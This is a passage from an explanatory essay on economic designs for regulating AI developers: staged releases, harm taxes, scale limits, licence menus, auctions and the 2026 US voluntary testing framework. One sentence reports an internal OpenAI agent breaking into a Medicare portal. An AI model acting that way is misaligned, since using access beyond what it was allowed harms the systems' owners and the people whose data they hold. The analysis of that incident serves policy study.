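The developer bears little of the harm to outsiders and also expects that harm to be smaller than society does. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this difference in beliefs as honest disagreement, in which neither side has evidence that the other lacks.

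Suppose a model has 100 million potential users and is worth $10 to each of them in each period. The regulator thinks the model is equally likely to do outsiders no harm or $70 of harm per user. Expected harm is then $35 per user, so each early user costs society a net $25. If the release shows that the model is harmless, society gains $10 per user in the second period, or $1 billion in total. The probability of this is one half, so an informative result is worth $500 million. In the table, κ is 100 million, α is one half and sums are in millions of dollars.

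| Users in the first period | Chance of an informative result | Expected loss in the first period | Expected gain in the second period | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 5% | 6.25 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 1 million | 10% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 million | 20% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 million | 100% | 2,500 | 500 | −2,000 |

The best first release goes to 1 million users. In general, with N potential users, the best size is

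μ = κ[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α)),

where Λ is the expected gain per potential user from an informative result, divided by the expected loss on each early user. Here Λ is 5/25, or 0.2. If the release reveals nothing, the regulator keeps the model off the market, because expected harm still exceeds the benefit.

### Why a tax on harm misses the right size

Suppose the regulator instead lets the developer decide and makes it pay for whatever harm occurs. A developer that shared the regulator's beliefs would choose 1 million users. But if the developer believes the chance of harm is only 10 percent, it expects to pay $7 for each user and charge $10, so it sells to all 100 million at once. The regulator expects this to cost society $2 billion over the two periods.

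The regulator could base the charge on its own forecast of harm instead of the developer's. It would set the charge at $35 for each early user, then adjust it in the second period to reflect what the release revealed. This prevents an immediate full release, but the developer's beliefs still affect how much it wants to test. The developer thinks a good result is 90 percent likely, so it values an informative release at $900 million instead of $500 million. It therefore releases the model to 3.24 million users, and society's expected net gain falls from $25 million to $9 million. A developer that was certain its model was safe would choose 4 million users, which would reduce the expected net gain to zero.

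A charge of $55 would bring the optimistic developer back to 1 million users, while $35 is the right charge for a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs. But the regulator cannot observe beliefs, and if it asks, the optimistic developer will claim to share the regulator's beliefs and pay $35.

The regulator could settle for a single charge. If half of developers are optimists and half share its beliefs, the best charge is about $48. Optimists then release to 1.4 million users and the others to 440,000, for an average net gain of $23.1 million. That is 8 percent below the ideal, so the case against a tax is weak in this example. The loss grows as developers' beliefs diverge, and the regulator also needs to know how common each belief is.

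### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro and colleagues achieve the ideal outcome by limiting the number of users. In the first period, the regulator allows full release if expected harm is low enough and otherwise caps the release at the best size for a test. In the second, it uses the results to approve the model for everyone or order its withdrawal. In the example with a cap of 1 million users, every developer releases to the full million whatever its beliefs, because it would like to sell to more people. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what developers believe.

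Like other safety rules, this one works even if the developer could not pay for the harm. It also doesn't require the regulator to promise anything, because the regulator will still want to approve safe models and withdraw dangerous ones once the results arrive. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could work too if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right size, but such a tax would in effect be a cap.

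Financial regulators already run schemes of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German transport authorities do something similar with self-driving vehicles, and the EU AI Act provides for AI sandboxes.

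The rule works only if the regulator can reliably tell from the trial whether the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model looks harmless in the trial more than one time in six, even a clean result leaves expected harm above $10 per user, so the trial can never justify a full release. Slow harms are easy to miss in a trial that lasts a few months. The developer also runs the service and holds the records, so the regulator may need the audits described earlier to know what happened.

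Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, which is harder to accept if the developer is optimistic because it knows more. If the true chance of harm in the example is 10 percent, releasing the model to everyone at once would bring an expected $1.2 billion over the two periods. The two-stage rule would bring $93 million, mainly because the small trial usually reveals nothing and the regulator then refuses approval.

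### When the developer learns in private

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns more than its regulator. The developer scales up a technology in irreversible steps, privately learns whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and decides when to stop. Given the same belief about the danger, the developer would go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator sees how far the developer has gone, but does not know what it has learned, what it might learn later or how quickly. Like Guo and Shmaya's price regulator, this regulator looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

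Suppose each unit of scale earns the developer $1 billion if the technology is beneficial and costs it $1 billion if the technology is harmful. The public separately gains or loses the same amount, and a harmful technology also does the public extra damage equal to $0.05 billion times the square of the number of units. This extra damage is $5 billion at 10 units and $500 billion at 100 units, the maximum scale. The developer and the regulator both start 60 percent confident that the technology is beneficial.

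Now suppose the developer runs an early study. About one time in eleven, the study proves that the technology is harmful and the developer stops. Otherwise the developer's confidence rises slightly, to 66 percent. The table gives the regulator's expected payoff in billions of dollars, including revenue, under three rules.

| Rule | Developer learns nothing | Developer runs the study |
|---|---|---|
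| No regulation | −180 | −125 |
| Tax of $0.3 billion per unit | 0 | −98 |
| Fee of $2 billion and a limit of 10 units | 2 | 3.4 |

The tax works if the developer learns nothing. At 60 percent confidence, it expects to earn $0.2 billion a unit, so a tax of $0.3 billion a unit keeps it from starting. If it learns enough to become 66 percent confident, it expects $0.32 billion a unit, so it pays the tax and continues to 100 units. A regulator with the same confidence would stop at about 9. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, meaning that the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would not be.

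Raising the tax does not solve the problem. For any tax below $1 billion a unit, there is a level of confidence at which the developer is just willing to continue but the regulator would want it to stop. The resulting loss grows without bound as the largest possible scale increases. A tax above $1 billion a unit stops even a developer that is certain of the benefits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that in the worst case for a linear tax, the developer learns nothing at first and then faces a risk of bad news at each step. Each step without bad news makes the developer just optimistic enough to take another. People may respond this way to any technology whose harms come as rare disasters, because each year without one reassures them.

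The fixed fee with a hard limit gives the best guarantee. If U(L) is what the developer expects to gain from going to scale L at its starting belief, and V(L) is what the regulator expects to gain, the limit maximises U(L) + V(L) and the fee equals U(L) at that limit. In the example, U(L) is 0.2L and V(L) is 0.2L − 0.02L², so the limit is 10 units and the fee is $2 billion.

A developer that expects to learn nothing is just willing to pay this fee, and the chance of learning something makes joining more attractive. Once it has paid, it owes no tax on further steps. If bad news then persuades it to stop early, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. If it stays optimistic, it continues to the limit. On average, across everything the developer might learn, the regulator therefore does at least as well as if the developer had learned nothing and gone to 10 units. That guarantees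 the regulator $2 billion, and no rule can guarantee more, because the developer may learn nothing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fee with a limit remains the best rule when the regulator is also unsure about the developer's payoffs. An agency that puts no value on revenue can apply the same reasoning but set a lower limit. In the example, it would set the limit at 5 units, which maximizes its expected payoff at $0.5 billion.

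The guarantee holds development back if the technology turns out well. With 99 percent confidence, the regulator would want to allow 100 units, but a developer with 66 percent confidence also wants to reach that scale and would claim to be 99 percent confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the limit move only when the regulator's own knowledge changes. If the regulator's research raised its confidence to 80 percent and it expected to learn nothing more, it would raise the limit to 60 units. If its confidence fell to 50 percent, it would halt development at the current scale. They suggest that scale could stand for the number of operations used to train a model. The pace of development then depends on the regulator's expertise, so a government that wants faster progress has a reason to pay for better testers.

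### Approval as a test that applicants choose to take

A limit on scale applies to everyone, but an approval agency usually judges one application at a time. If applying costs nothing, a developer that expects to fail may as well try its luck. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the applicant's expected profit as

reward × chance of passing − upfront cost.

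Suppose approval is worth $100 million, and a test passes 95 percent of safe models and 25 percent of dangerous ones. A developer that thinks its model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous expects to pass with 88 percent probability, while one that thinks the chance is 90 percent expects to pass with 32 percent probability. If the entry fee is $40 million, the first developer expects to make $48 million, and the second expects to lose $8 million and so does not apply.

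If 100 developers of each kind apply for free, the agency approves 95 safe models and 25 dangerous ones on average. With the fee, it approves about 86 safe models and two or three dangerous ones, although the test is no better.

The fee has to rise with the value of approval. If approval is worth $1 billion, the worried developer expects $320 million from trying, so a $40 million fee no longer deters it. A fee above $320 million would deter it, but might also exclude a startup with a safe model and little cash. Instead of raising the fee, the agency could make the test harder to pass by luck. The upfront cost need not go to the government, since making the developer pay for an expensive trial has the same effect. No fee deters a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe.

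An agency can learn more by offering a choice of tests. Shi and colleagues study menus in which each option has its own standard of evidence, reward and upfront cost. Suppose the agency charges $50 million for the test above and adds a stricter test for $18 million, which passes 60 percent of safe models and 2 percent of dangerous ones. The table shows expected profits in millions of dollars when approval is again worth $100 million.

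| Developer's own estimate of the chance of danger | Lenient test, $50 million | Strict test, $18 million | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 36.2 | Lenient |
| 50% | 10 | 13 | Strict |
| 90% | −18 | −10.2 | Neither |

The agency can thus be more sceptical of models that their own developers doubt, without asking anyone for an estimate. The lenient test must cost between $29 million and $33.8 million more than the strict one to separate the first two developers, which is a narrow range. Shi and colleagues prove that a separating menu always exists if the agency can vary the rewards as well as the standards and costs. If the reward is fixed, the statistical properties of the tests determine which developers the menu can separate. They also find that a menu can cost the agency almost no more than a single test, because confident applicants value a more lenient standard.

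*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* replaces the pass mark with licences that let a developer earn more as favourable evidence accumulates. For example, suppose a model must refuse more than 90 percent of dangerous requests. The developer pays a $15 million entry fee for a licence that initially lets it earn up to $15 million. Each refusal in the test raises this limit by 5 percent, to a maximum of $250 million, and each failure to refuse cuts it by 45 percent.

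If a model refuses exactly 90 percent of requests, the amount its developer may earn stays the same on average with each request, so the developer can expect at most to recover the fee. If the model refuses 85 percent, that amount shrinks by an average of 2.5 percent per request, and after 100 requests the developer can expect to earn at most about $1.2 million. A model that refuses 99 percent has a 98 percent chance of reaching the maximum. In general, non-compliant developers stay out if no licence on the menu gives them expected revenue above the entry fee.

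One of the paper's experiments tested image classifiers on bird photographs, with a fee of 15 and a licence capped at 250. A classifier that relied on the background of each picture never earned back the fee. A classifier trained to rely less on backgrounds reached the cap.

A regulator can keep out every non-compliant developer while attracting every compliant one only if the distributions of evidence that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that if two models break the rule, any random mixture of them must break it too.

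Suppose a model breaks the rule if it fails more than 20 percent of the time on either of two tests. One model fails 30 percent of the time on the first test and never on the second, while another does the reverse. A developer that tosses a coin to decide which model to submit fails each test 15 percent of the time on average, which satisfies the rule. Its expected revenue from any licence is the average of what the two models would earn, so if the coin toss is profitable, at least one of the non-compliant models must be too.

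A limit on the sum of the two failure rates avoids this, because the mixture's total is 30 percent, the same as each model's. But it may let through a model with one serious weakness. The agency could also make the developer commit to one model and test that model many times, which would expose the 30 percent failure rate.

### Early access in 2026

The American government chose early access to models without the power to block their release. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, chosen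 jointly by the government and the developer. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that this closely resembles a mandatory requirement the administration revoked in January 2025.

The two-stage rule is valuable because the regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market. A voluntary framework that gives access first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to the public resembles a staged release, but it leaves that decision to the developer. An optimistic developer may release the model after a result that would have led the regulator to refuse. Early access still gives the government time to protect its own systems.

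Self-selection also works differently when testing is voluntary. If a test is required to enter the market, a developer that expects to fail can avoid it only by staying out of the market. Under the American framework, that developer can skip the test and release its model anyway, so the government may not get to test the models that most need it. Developers may still take part to win government contracts or avoid stricter rules.

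The White House finalised the framework on 3 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it covers hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

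Some secrecy is useful, because developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. But a developer that does not know the standard cannot judge its chance of meeting it, and entry fees and menus depend on that judgement. An agency could publish what it measures and the pass mark, and keep only the test questions secret.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows that a developer may stage a release without a rule requiring it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the limited release in their model, and say that when they first presented the paper, many people thought such restraint implausible.

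The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose defenders as the early users. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, each early user does as much harm as a later one would, so a trial is representative. Trusted users make a trial much safer, but they reveal little about what criminals would do with the AI model. A regulator that saw no attacks during such a trial would have learned less than from a representative trial with the same number of users, and would also need expert testers to attempt misuse.

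Outside authorities also needed Anthropic's consent to access Mythos. PPC Land reports that the European Commission did not confirm an access agreement until 1 June, almost two months after the April announcement.

### Internal use and a waiting period

Approval before public release comes too late to prevent harm from models that a developer is already using internally. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was internal. Developers also use new models to help build the next ones, and they keep what they learned from a model's research even after they switch it off. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that no step can be undone fits this use well.

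In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that far too short.

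Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes that superintelligence is six model generations away, so the delay would be 360 days if all research stopped for 60 days after each one.

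A wait limits the developer's speed, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule limits how far the developer may go until the regulator knows more. If the regulator in their model learns nothing during the 60 days, it has no reason to raise the limit afterward. A wait is therefore most useful if somebody tests the AI model during it and can extend it after a bad result. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other principles in Amodei's proposal, which include outside testing and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could give a regulator the knowledge it needs to decide whether the developer should continue.

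### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which a trial has no value, because nobody can act on the results. The regulator should then allow the release only if expected benefits exceed expected harm at the outset. In their setting, with the numbers used above, the regulator should allow the release of a model that is worth $10 to each user but might do $70 of harm only if the chance of danger is below one in seven. If the release were reversible, the regulator could begin a trial even with a 50% chance of danger.

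Many releases lie between these extremes. Suppose the developer can withdraw a hosted model, but any harm its early users have begun to cause continues in the second period, perhaps because they kept attack tools the model wrote. Each early user then costs society an expected $60 instead of $25. The best trial shrinks from 1 million users to about 174,000, and its expected net gain falls from $25 million to about $10 million.

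A developer can keep the option to withdraw a model by first offering it through its own servers and publishing the weights only if that trial goes well. It is hard to predict from a hosted trial what people will do with the weights, because they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Suppose the trial misses 10 percent of dangers in the hosted version but 30 percent of those that appear after such changes. If the chance of danger was 50 percent before the trial, a clean result reduces it to 9 percent for the hosted model and 23 percent for the one with published weights. The regulator could approve wider hosted access on that evidence, but it should ask for tests on versions without safeguards before allowing the developer to publish the weights.

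## Several firms: comparison, auctions and competing advice

An agency that tests one model at a time cannot always tell whether a poor result reflects a careless developer or a hard test. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the dangerous requests in a new test. If two rivals' models refuse 97 and 95 percent of the same requests, the first model's developer could probably have done better. If they refuse 89 and 91 percent, the test was probably hard. Economists call regulation by comparison "yardstick competition". It works even for firms that never compete for the same customers.

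### Paying each firm by the others' costs

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing a regulated firm's price on the costs of identical firms. In Armstrong and Sappington's version, each firm is the only supplier in its own town. The regulator sees each firm's unit cost and its spending on cost reduction, but does not know the demand curve or how far spending can lower costs. It sets each firm's price at the average unit cost of the other firms, and pays each firm the average of their spending on cost reduction.

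Suppose three water companies, A, B and C, serve three similar towns. Customers in each town buy 10 − p million units at a price of p dollars. A unit costs $6 to supply unless the company invests, and an investment of 1.5(6 − c)² million dollars reduces that cost to c dollars. B and C have each spent $6 million to reach a unit cost of $4. A must therefore charge $4, at which it sells 6 million units, and it receives $6 million for its investment however much it spends. The table shows A's options in millions of dollars.

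| A's unit cost | A's investment | Profit or loss on sales | Payment for investment | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0 | −12 | 6 | −6 |
| $5 | 1.5 | −6 | 6 | −1.5 |
| $4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| $3 | 13.5 | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |

A does best by matching the others' unit cost of $4, which is also the cost a fully informed regulator would choose. A's own costs affect neither its price nor its payment, so it gains nothing by inflating them and keeps every dollar it saves. If all three companies had a unit cost of $5, any one of them could earn about $670,000 by cutting its cost, so they would not stay at $5. At $4 none of them earns any rent, whereas a regulator using menus for a single firm had to leave it some.

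Shleifer pointed out that Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, paid hospitals in a very similar way, at rates based on the patient's diagnosis.

The rule requires firms to face similar conditions. If hilly terrain adds $1 to A's unit cost, A loses $6 million even when it invests the right amount. Shleifer extended the rule to differences the regulator can observe, but any differences it overlooks will push some firms into losses and leave others with rent. Luck causes a similar problem when it affects only one town, as a burst main does, because the comparison cancels out only shared events such as a drought that hits all three. Armstrong and Sappington note that if firms dislike risk, the regulator should usually still compare them but make less of their pay depend on the comparison.

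The rule also discourages firms from sharing what they learn. Suppose A finds a technique that lowers its own unit cost by $1 and would lower the other two companies' unit costs by 20 cents if they copied it. If A shares the technique, the three companies save $8.4 million in total, but A's price falls by 20 cents, so A keeps only $4.8 million of its own $6 million saving. It would keep the full $6 million by not sharing.

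### A yardstick for AI developers

Suppose an agency compares developers' safety spending by requiring each of three developers to spend at least the average of the other two. All three comply if each spends $100 million, but also if each spends $10 million. The water companies reach the efficient cost because each gains by investing whenever costs are too high. Developers that would rather spend less have no such reason to raise the average. Their safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending.

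Comparing test results is more promising. Suppose three developers' models comply with 3, 5 and 10 percent of dangerous requests. The agency charges each developer $2 million for every percentage point by which its model does worse than the average of the others, and pays the developer at the same rate if its model does better. The worst developer pays $12 million, and the other two receive $9 million and $3 million. The charges always equal the payouts, so the agency needs the power to charge developers but no budget of its own. Each developer gains $2 million for every point its model improves, and a harder test that raises all three failure rates by the same number of points leaves the payments unchanged.

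That last property is also a weakness. If all three models share a dangerous flaw, perhaps because their developers train them in similar ways, no developer is penalized for it. The agency therefore still needs a minimum standard. It must also run the same test on every model itself, because figures that developers produce on their own data, such as the loss curves Anthropic and OpenAI published, are not comparable. A developer that shares a fix with its rivals also loses $2 million for each point by which their models improve, which is a serious drawback in a field where shared safety research benefits everyone.

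### When firms coordinate

The regulator can also compare what firms report about themselves. Suppose two utilities in different towns each have a unit cost of $2 or $4, and each one's cost predicts the other's as well as the inaccurate audit did in the earlier example. The regulator can then replace the audit with the other utility's report and keep the same payments. A utility that reports high costs pays $36 million if the other reports low costs and receives $24 million if the other also reports high costs. If one utility is honest, the other gains nothing by lying.

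But if both utilities always report high costs, each collects $24 million, and one that really has low costs makes $36 million in all. Neither would gain by being the only one to report honestly, so this is also an equilibrium. Armstrong and Sappington cite work showing how a regulator can redesign the rewards to rule out such equilibria. Explicit agreements between firms are harder to counter. Armstrong and Sappington report a result by Thomas Tangerås that when firms can coordinate, yardstick competition becomes almost worthless as their costs become perfectly correlated. Without coordination, comparing firms is most informative when their costs are perfectly correlated.

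Collusion is less attractive when the regulator uses costs it can observe. The three water companies could agree not to invest. Each would then have a unit cost of $6, charge $6 and break even. This would save their managers some work, but a company that broke the agreement would earn about $2.7 million. An agency regulating AI has the same reason to rely on results it measures itself. The few frontier developers have legitimate reasons to discuss safety with one another, so an outsider would struggle to spot an agreement on what to tell the agency.

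### Auctioning the right to operate

Firms can compete to become the supplier even if a market has room for only one. Armstrong and Sappington add bidders to the Baron–Myerson model. Each bidder reports its cost, and the regulator picks a low-cost firm if there is one. The table uses the earlier utility example, with a unit cost that is equally likely to be $2 or $4 and a regulator that cares only about consumers. Rent and welfare are in millions of dollars.

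| Bidders | Chance that the winner has low costs | Price if the winner has high costs | Rent of a low-cost winner | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $6 | 8.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 75% | $6 | 2.7 | 26 |
| 3 | 88% | $6 | 1.1 | 29 |
| 5 | 97% | $6 | 0.3 | 31.3 |

A second bidder makes it more likely that the regulator finds a low-cost firm. It also reduces that firm's rent, because a firm that exaggerates its costs may now lose the contract. Expected welfare rises to 26, more than the 25 that a fully informed regulator could get from a single firm.

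The price for a high-cost winner stays at $6, above its $4 cost, however many firms bid. With more bidders, a low-cost firm is less tempted to lie about its cost, which calls for a smaller gap between price and cost. But the winner is also more likely to be a low-cost firm that collects rent, which calls for a larger gap. These two effects cancel exactly when the bidders' costs are independent.

Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, found the same separation when the winner can also reduce its costs through unseen effort. The winner receives a cost-sharing contract like those in their one-firm menu. Its share of any overrun depends only on its own announced cost, while its fixed payment also depends on the second-lowest announcement. In the earlier example, a firm of type 2.5 bears 88 percent of an overrun and makes a profit of $413,000 if it is the only candidate.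 If it beats a rival of type 2.75, it still bears 88 percent, but its profit falls to about $214,000. The auction determines which firm does the job and how much rent it keeps, but the contract is still needed to motivate effort.

An auction for the right to operate an AI service could easily favor a developer that neglects safety. Suppose the right is worth $130 million before safety costs, and proper safety work costs $30 million. A careful developer will bid up to $100 million, while one that plans to skip the work will bid up to $130 million and win. Armstrong and Sappington describe the same problem with utility franchises, where contracts cannot specify every aspect of performance. They add that a winner may invest too little if it could soon lose the franchise, and that outsiders may not bid seriously against an incumbent that knows the business better.

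### An auction in safety

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by having developers compete on safety. Each developer's bid is what it spends to make its model comply with the regulator's standard. The auction is "all-pay" because the losers have spent their money too. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and rejects any model below it. It then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or a faster review. Both developers in a pair may release their models.

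With a minimum score alone, every developer that takes part does just enough to pass, because extra safety costs money and earns nothing. The reward changes this. If p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the reward is worth to a developer, and F(v) is the share of competitors that value it less, the developer's best bid is

b = p + vF(v) − the integral of F(z) from 0 to v.

Suppose the minimum costs $20 million to reach, and each competitor is equally likely to value the reward at any amount from zero to $10 million. The formula then gives a bid, in millions of dollars, of 20 + v²/20. A developer that values the reward at $4 million spends $20.8 million and wins 40 percent of the time, while one that values it at $10 million spends $25 million and always wins.

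The reward also attracts developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that values releasing a model at $19 million won't spend $20 million to meet a plain standard. If it also values the reward at $8 million, it expects a net gain of $3.2 million from competing for the reward, which makes entry worthwhile.

In the May 2026 version, Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by as much as 20 percent and participation by as much as 15 percent compared with a plain minimum. These figures are calculated from assumed distributions of what release and the reward are worth, not from observations of how developers behave. The gain in participation disappears when the minimum is so cheap to meet that everyone enters or so expensive that nobody does.

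Bornstein and colleagues' results depend on the assumptions that a single number can summarise a model's safety, that developers and the regulator test on similar data, and that a higher score always costs more. They checked the last assumption by training image classifiers to recognise gender. As the share of training images from a minority racial group rose from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from about 23 to 9. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness that has a well-defined measure. For frontier models, competition over a score would strengthen the incentive to neglect whatever the score leaves out, as Holmström and Milgrom's analysis predicts.

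Random pairing adds a smaller problem, since the second-safest model gets nothing if it is paired with the safest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times or basing each developer's share of the reward on its rank. Neither change prevents collusion. Two developers that agreed to meet only the minimum would save the extra spending, and each would still have an even chance of the reward if the regulator broke ties at random.

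### Why more advisers may tell a regulator less

Regulators also ask firms for advice. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that when firms cannot prove what they say, more firms can give a regulator worse information, even though rivals can contradict each other.

In their model, a regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology that may benefit or harm society. An incumbent earns all the profit in the existing market. If the regulator approves it, each firm launches a product based on the technology, and the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The firms know how good all the products will be, but the regulator does not.

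An entrant earns nothing without approval, so it recommends approval whenever its product would win the market, even if the product is harmful. The regulator learns from this who would win, but not whether the winning product is good. The incumbent has something to lose, so it recommends approval only if its new product would win and be better than its existing one. The regulator can therefore trust the incumbent's recommendation to approve, but if the incumbent recommends against approval, the technology may be bad, or it may be so good that a rival would take the incumbent's place.

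Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, independently of the others. With n firms, the incumbent recommends approval with probability (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Firms | Chance that the best new product beats the existing one | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval | Share of beneficial technologies that a cautious regulator rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
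| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 90% |

A regulator that cares above all about avoiding harm approves the technology only when the incumbent recommends approval. As the number of firms grows, the technology becomes almost certain to be beneficial, yet the chance of approval tends to zero. Such a regulator would be better off if the incumbent faced no competition. This would look like favouritism to an outsider, although the regulator is acting in what it sees as the public interest.

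A regulator that worries less about harm will approve by default once there are enough firms, because the best of many products is probably good. It then rejects the technology only if no firm recommends approval. In that case, the regulator can infer from the entrants' silence that the incumbent would win the market, and from the incumbent's opposition that its new product is worse. This happens less often when there are more entrants, so the regulator rarely gets a warning when the technology is harmful.

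Callander and Li illustrate the incumbent's influence with FM radio. In the 1930s the broadcaster RCA told the American regulator that FM signals would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator imposed restrictions that delayed the widespread use of FM for more than a decade, and RCA benefited once FM became widespread.

They propose three ways to get better advice. One is to promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. Suppose it earns $10 million a year now and could earn $25 million with its new product until a better rival arrives. If it values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, five years of protection are enough to make it recommend approval. But the regulator doesn't know these figures, so it may offer too little protection or delay competition longer than necessary.

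Another option is to open the existing market to entrants. The firm that wins that market is a credible adviser because it has something to lose, even if it is not the original incumbent. The regulator could also let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product, and the incumbent would then willingly recommend approval. In the model the incumbent pays nothing for the entrant, because the entrant could not have persuaded the regulator by itself. Callander and Li acknowledge that a price of zero would destroy an entrant's reason to innovate, so entrants would need more bargaining power for takeovers to help.

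The results depend on which equilibrium firms reach. With three or more firms, all of them could agree to tell the truth, and the regulator could ignore a lone liar. Callander and Li rule this out by assuming that firms with nothing at stake do not lobby. The results also depend on their assumption that one firm takes the whole market. If several firms profit from the existing market, the regulator has more credible advisers, but each knows mainly what is good for itself.

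Callander and Li present AI as a leading application. Their analysis best fits decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a powerful model's weights, and claims about distant effects on society. It fits less well when developers can demonstrate a danger or an agency can learn from a limited release. Frontier developers are also hard to divide into incumbents and entrants, because most already sell models and hope to replace them with better ones. An agency can still apply the basic reasoning by asking what each adviser would lose if the agency refused approval. Support from a developer whose existing business would suffer from a bad decision deserves more weight than support from one that would lose nothing.

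### Rules for firms in a supply chain

The firms an agency regulates may also be each other's business partners. The developer of a general-purpose model often sells access to a specialist firm that adapts the model for hospitals or banks, and both firms can make the final product safer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for only one of them.

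In their simplest model, safety is a single number and the product's revenue rises in proportion to it. The creator first brings the model to safety level x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Suppose the two split the revenue, which equals y, evenly. The table shows how different minimum safety levels affect both of them.

| Minimum for the creator | Minimum for the specialist | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
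|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without rules, each firm contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. If the law requires the specialist to bring safety to at least 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The creator stops doing safety work because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist then does all the work, barely breaks even and does no more than the law requires. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to 25%.

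Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A matching minimum of 0.25 for the creator prevents this here. A much stricter rule for the specialist also raises safety, but it lets the creator push costs onto the specialist until the specialist earns nothing. Any unexpected expense would then drive the specialist out of the market.

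With minimums of 0.50 and 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than without regulation. They could not have reached this outcome through an informal promise, because each would gain by doing less than it had agreed to do. The law makes their promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety, which gives both firms a reason to invest in it before any rule exists. If the harm falls on outsiders instead, a creator may do little safety work without a rule, so a weak rule for specialists would displace less of it. Representing safety as a single number also leaves out differences in what each firm can do. A hospital software company can check how an AI model handles patient records, but it may be unable to remove a dangerous ability that the AI model acquired in training, however strict the company's legal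 duties are.

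## Regulators that cannot commit or can be influenced

A regulator may break its promises to a firm, even when a law can make two firms' promises to each other credible. The menus described earlier work only if the firm believes the regulator will honour the option the firm picks. Their design also assumes that the officials running the scheme want what the public wants. In the 1980s economists began to study what happens when either assumption fails.

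### The ratchet effect

If a developer passes a safety test far more cheaply than the agency expected, the agency may set a harder test for the developer's next model. A developer that foresees this has a reason to pass narrowly or to make the work look difficult. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target received a bonus that year but faced a harder target the next. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of planning. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, repeat a story about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

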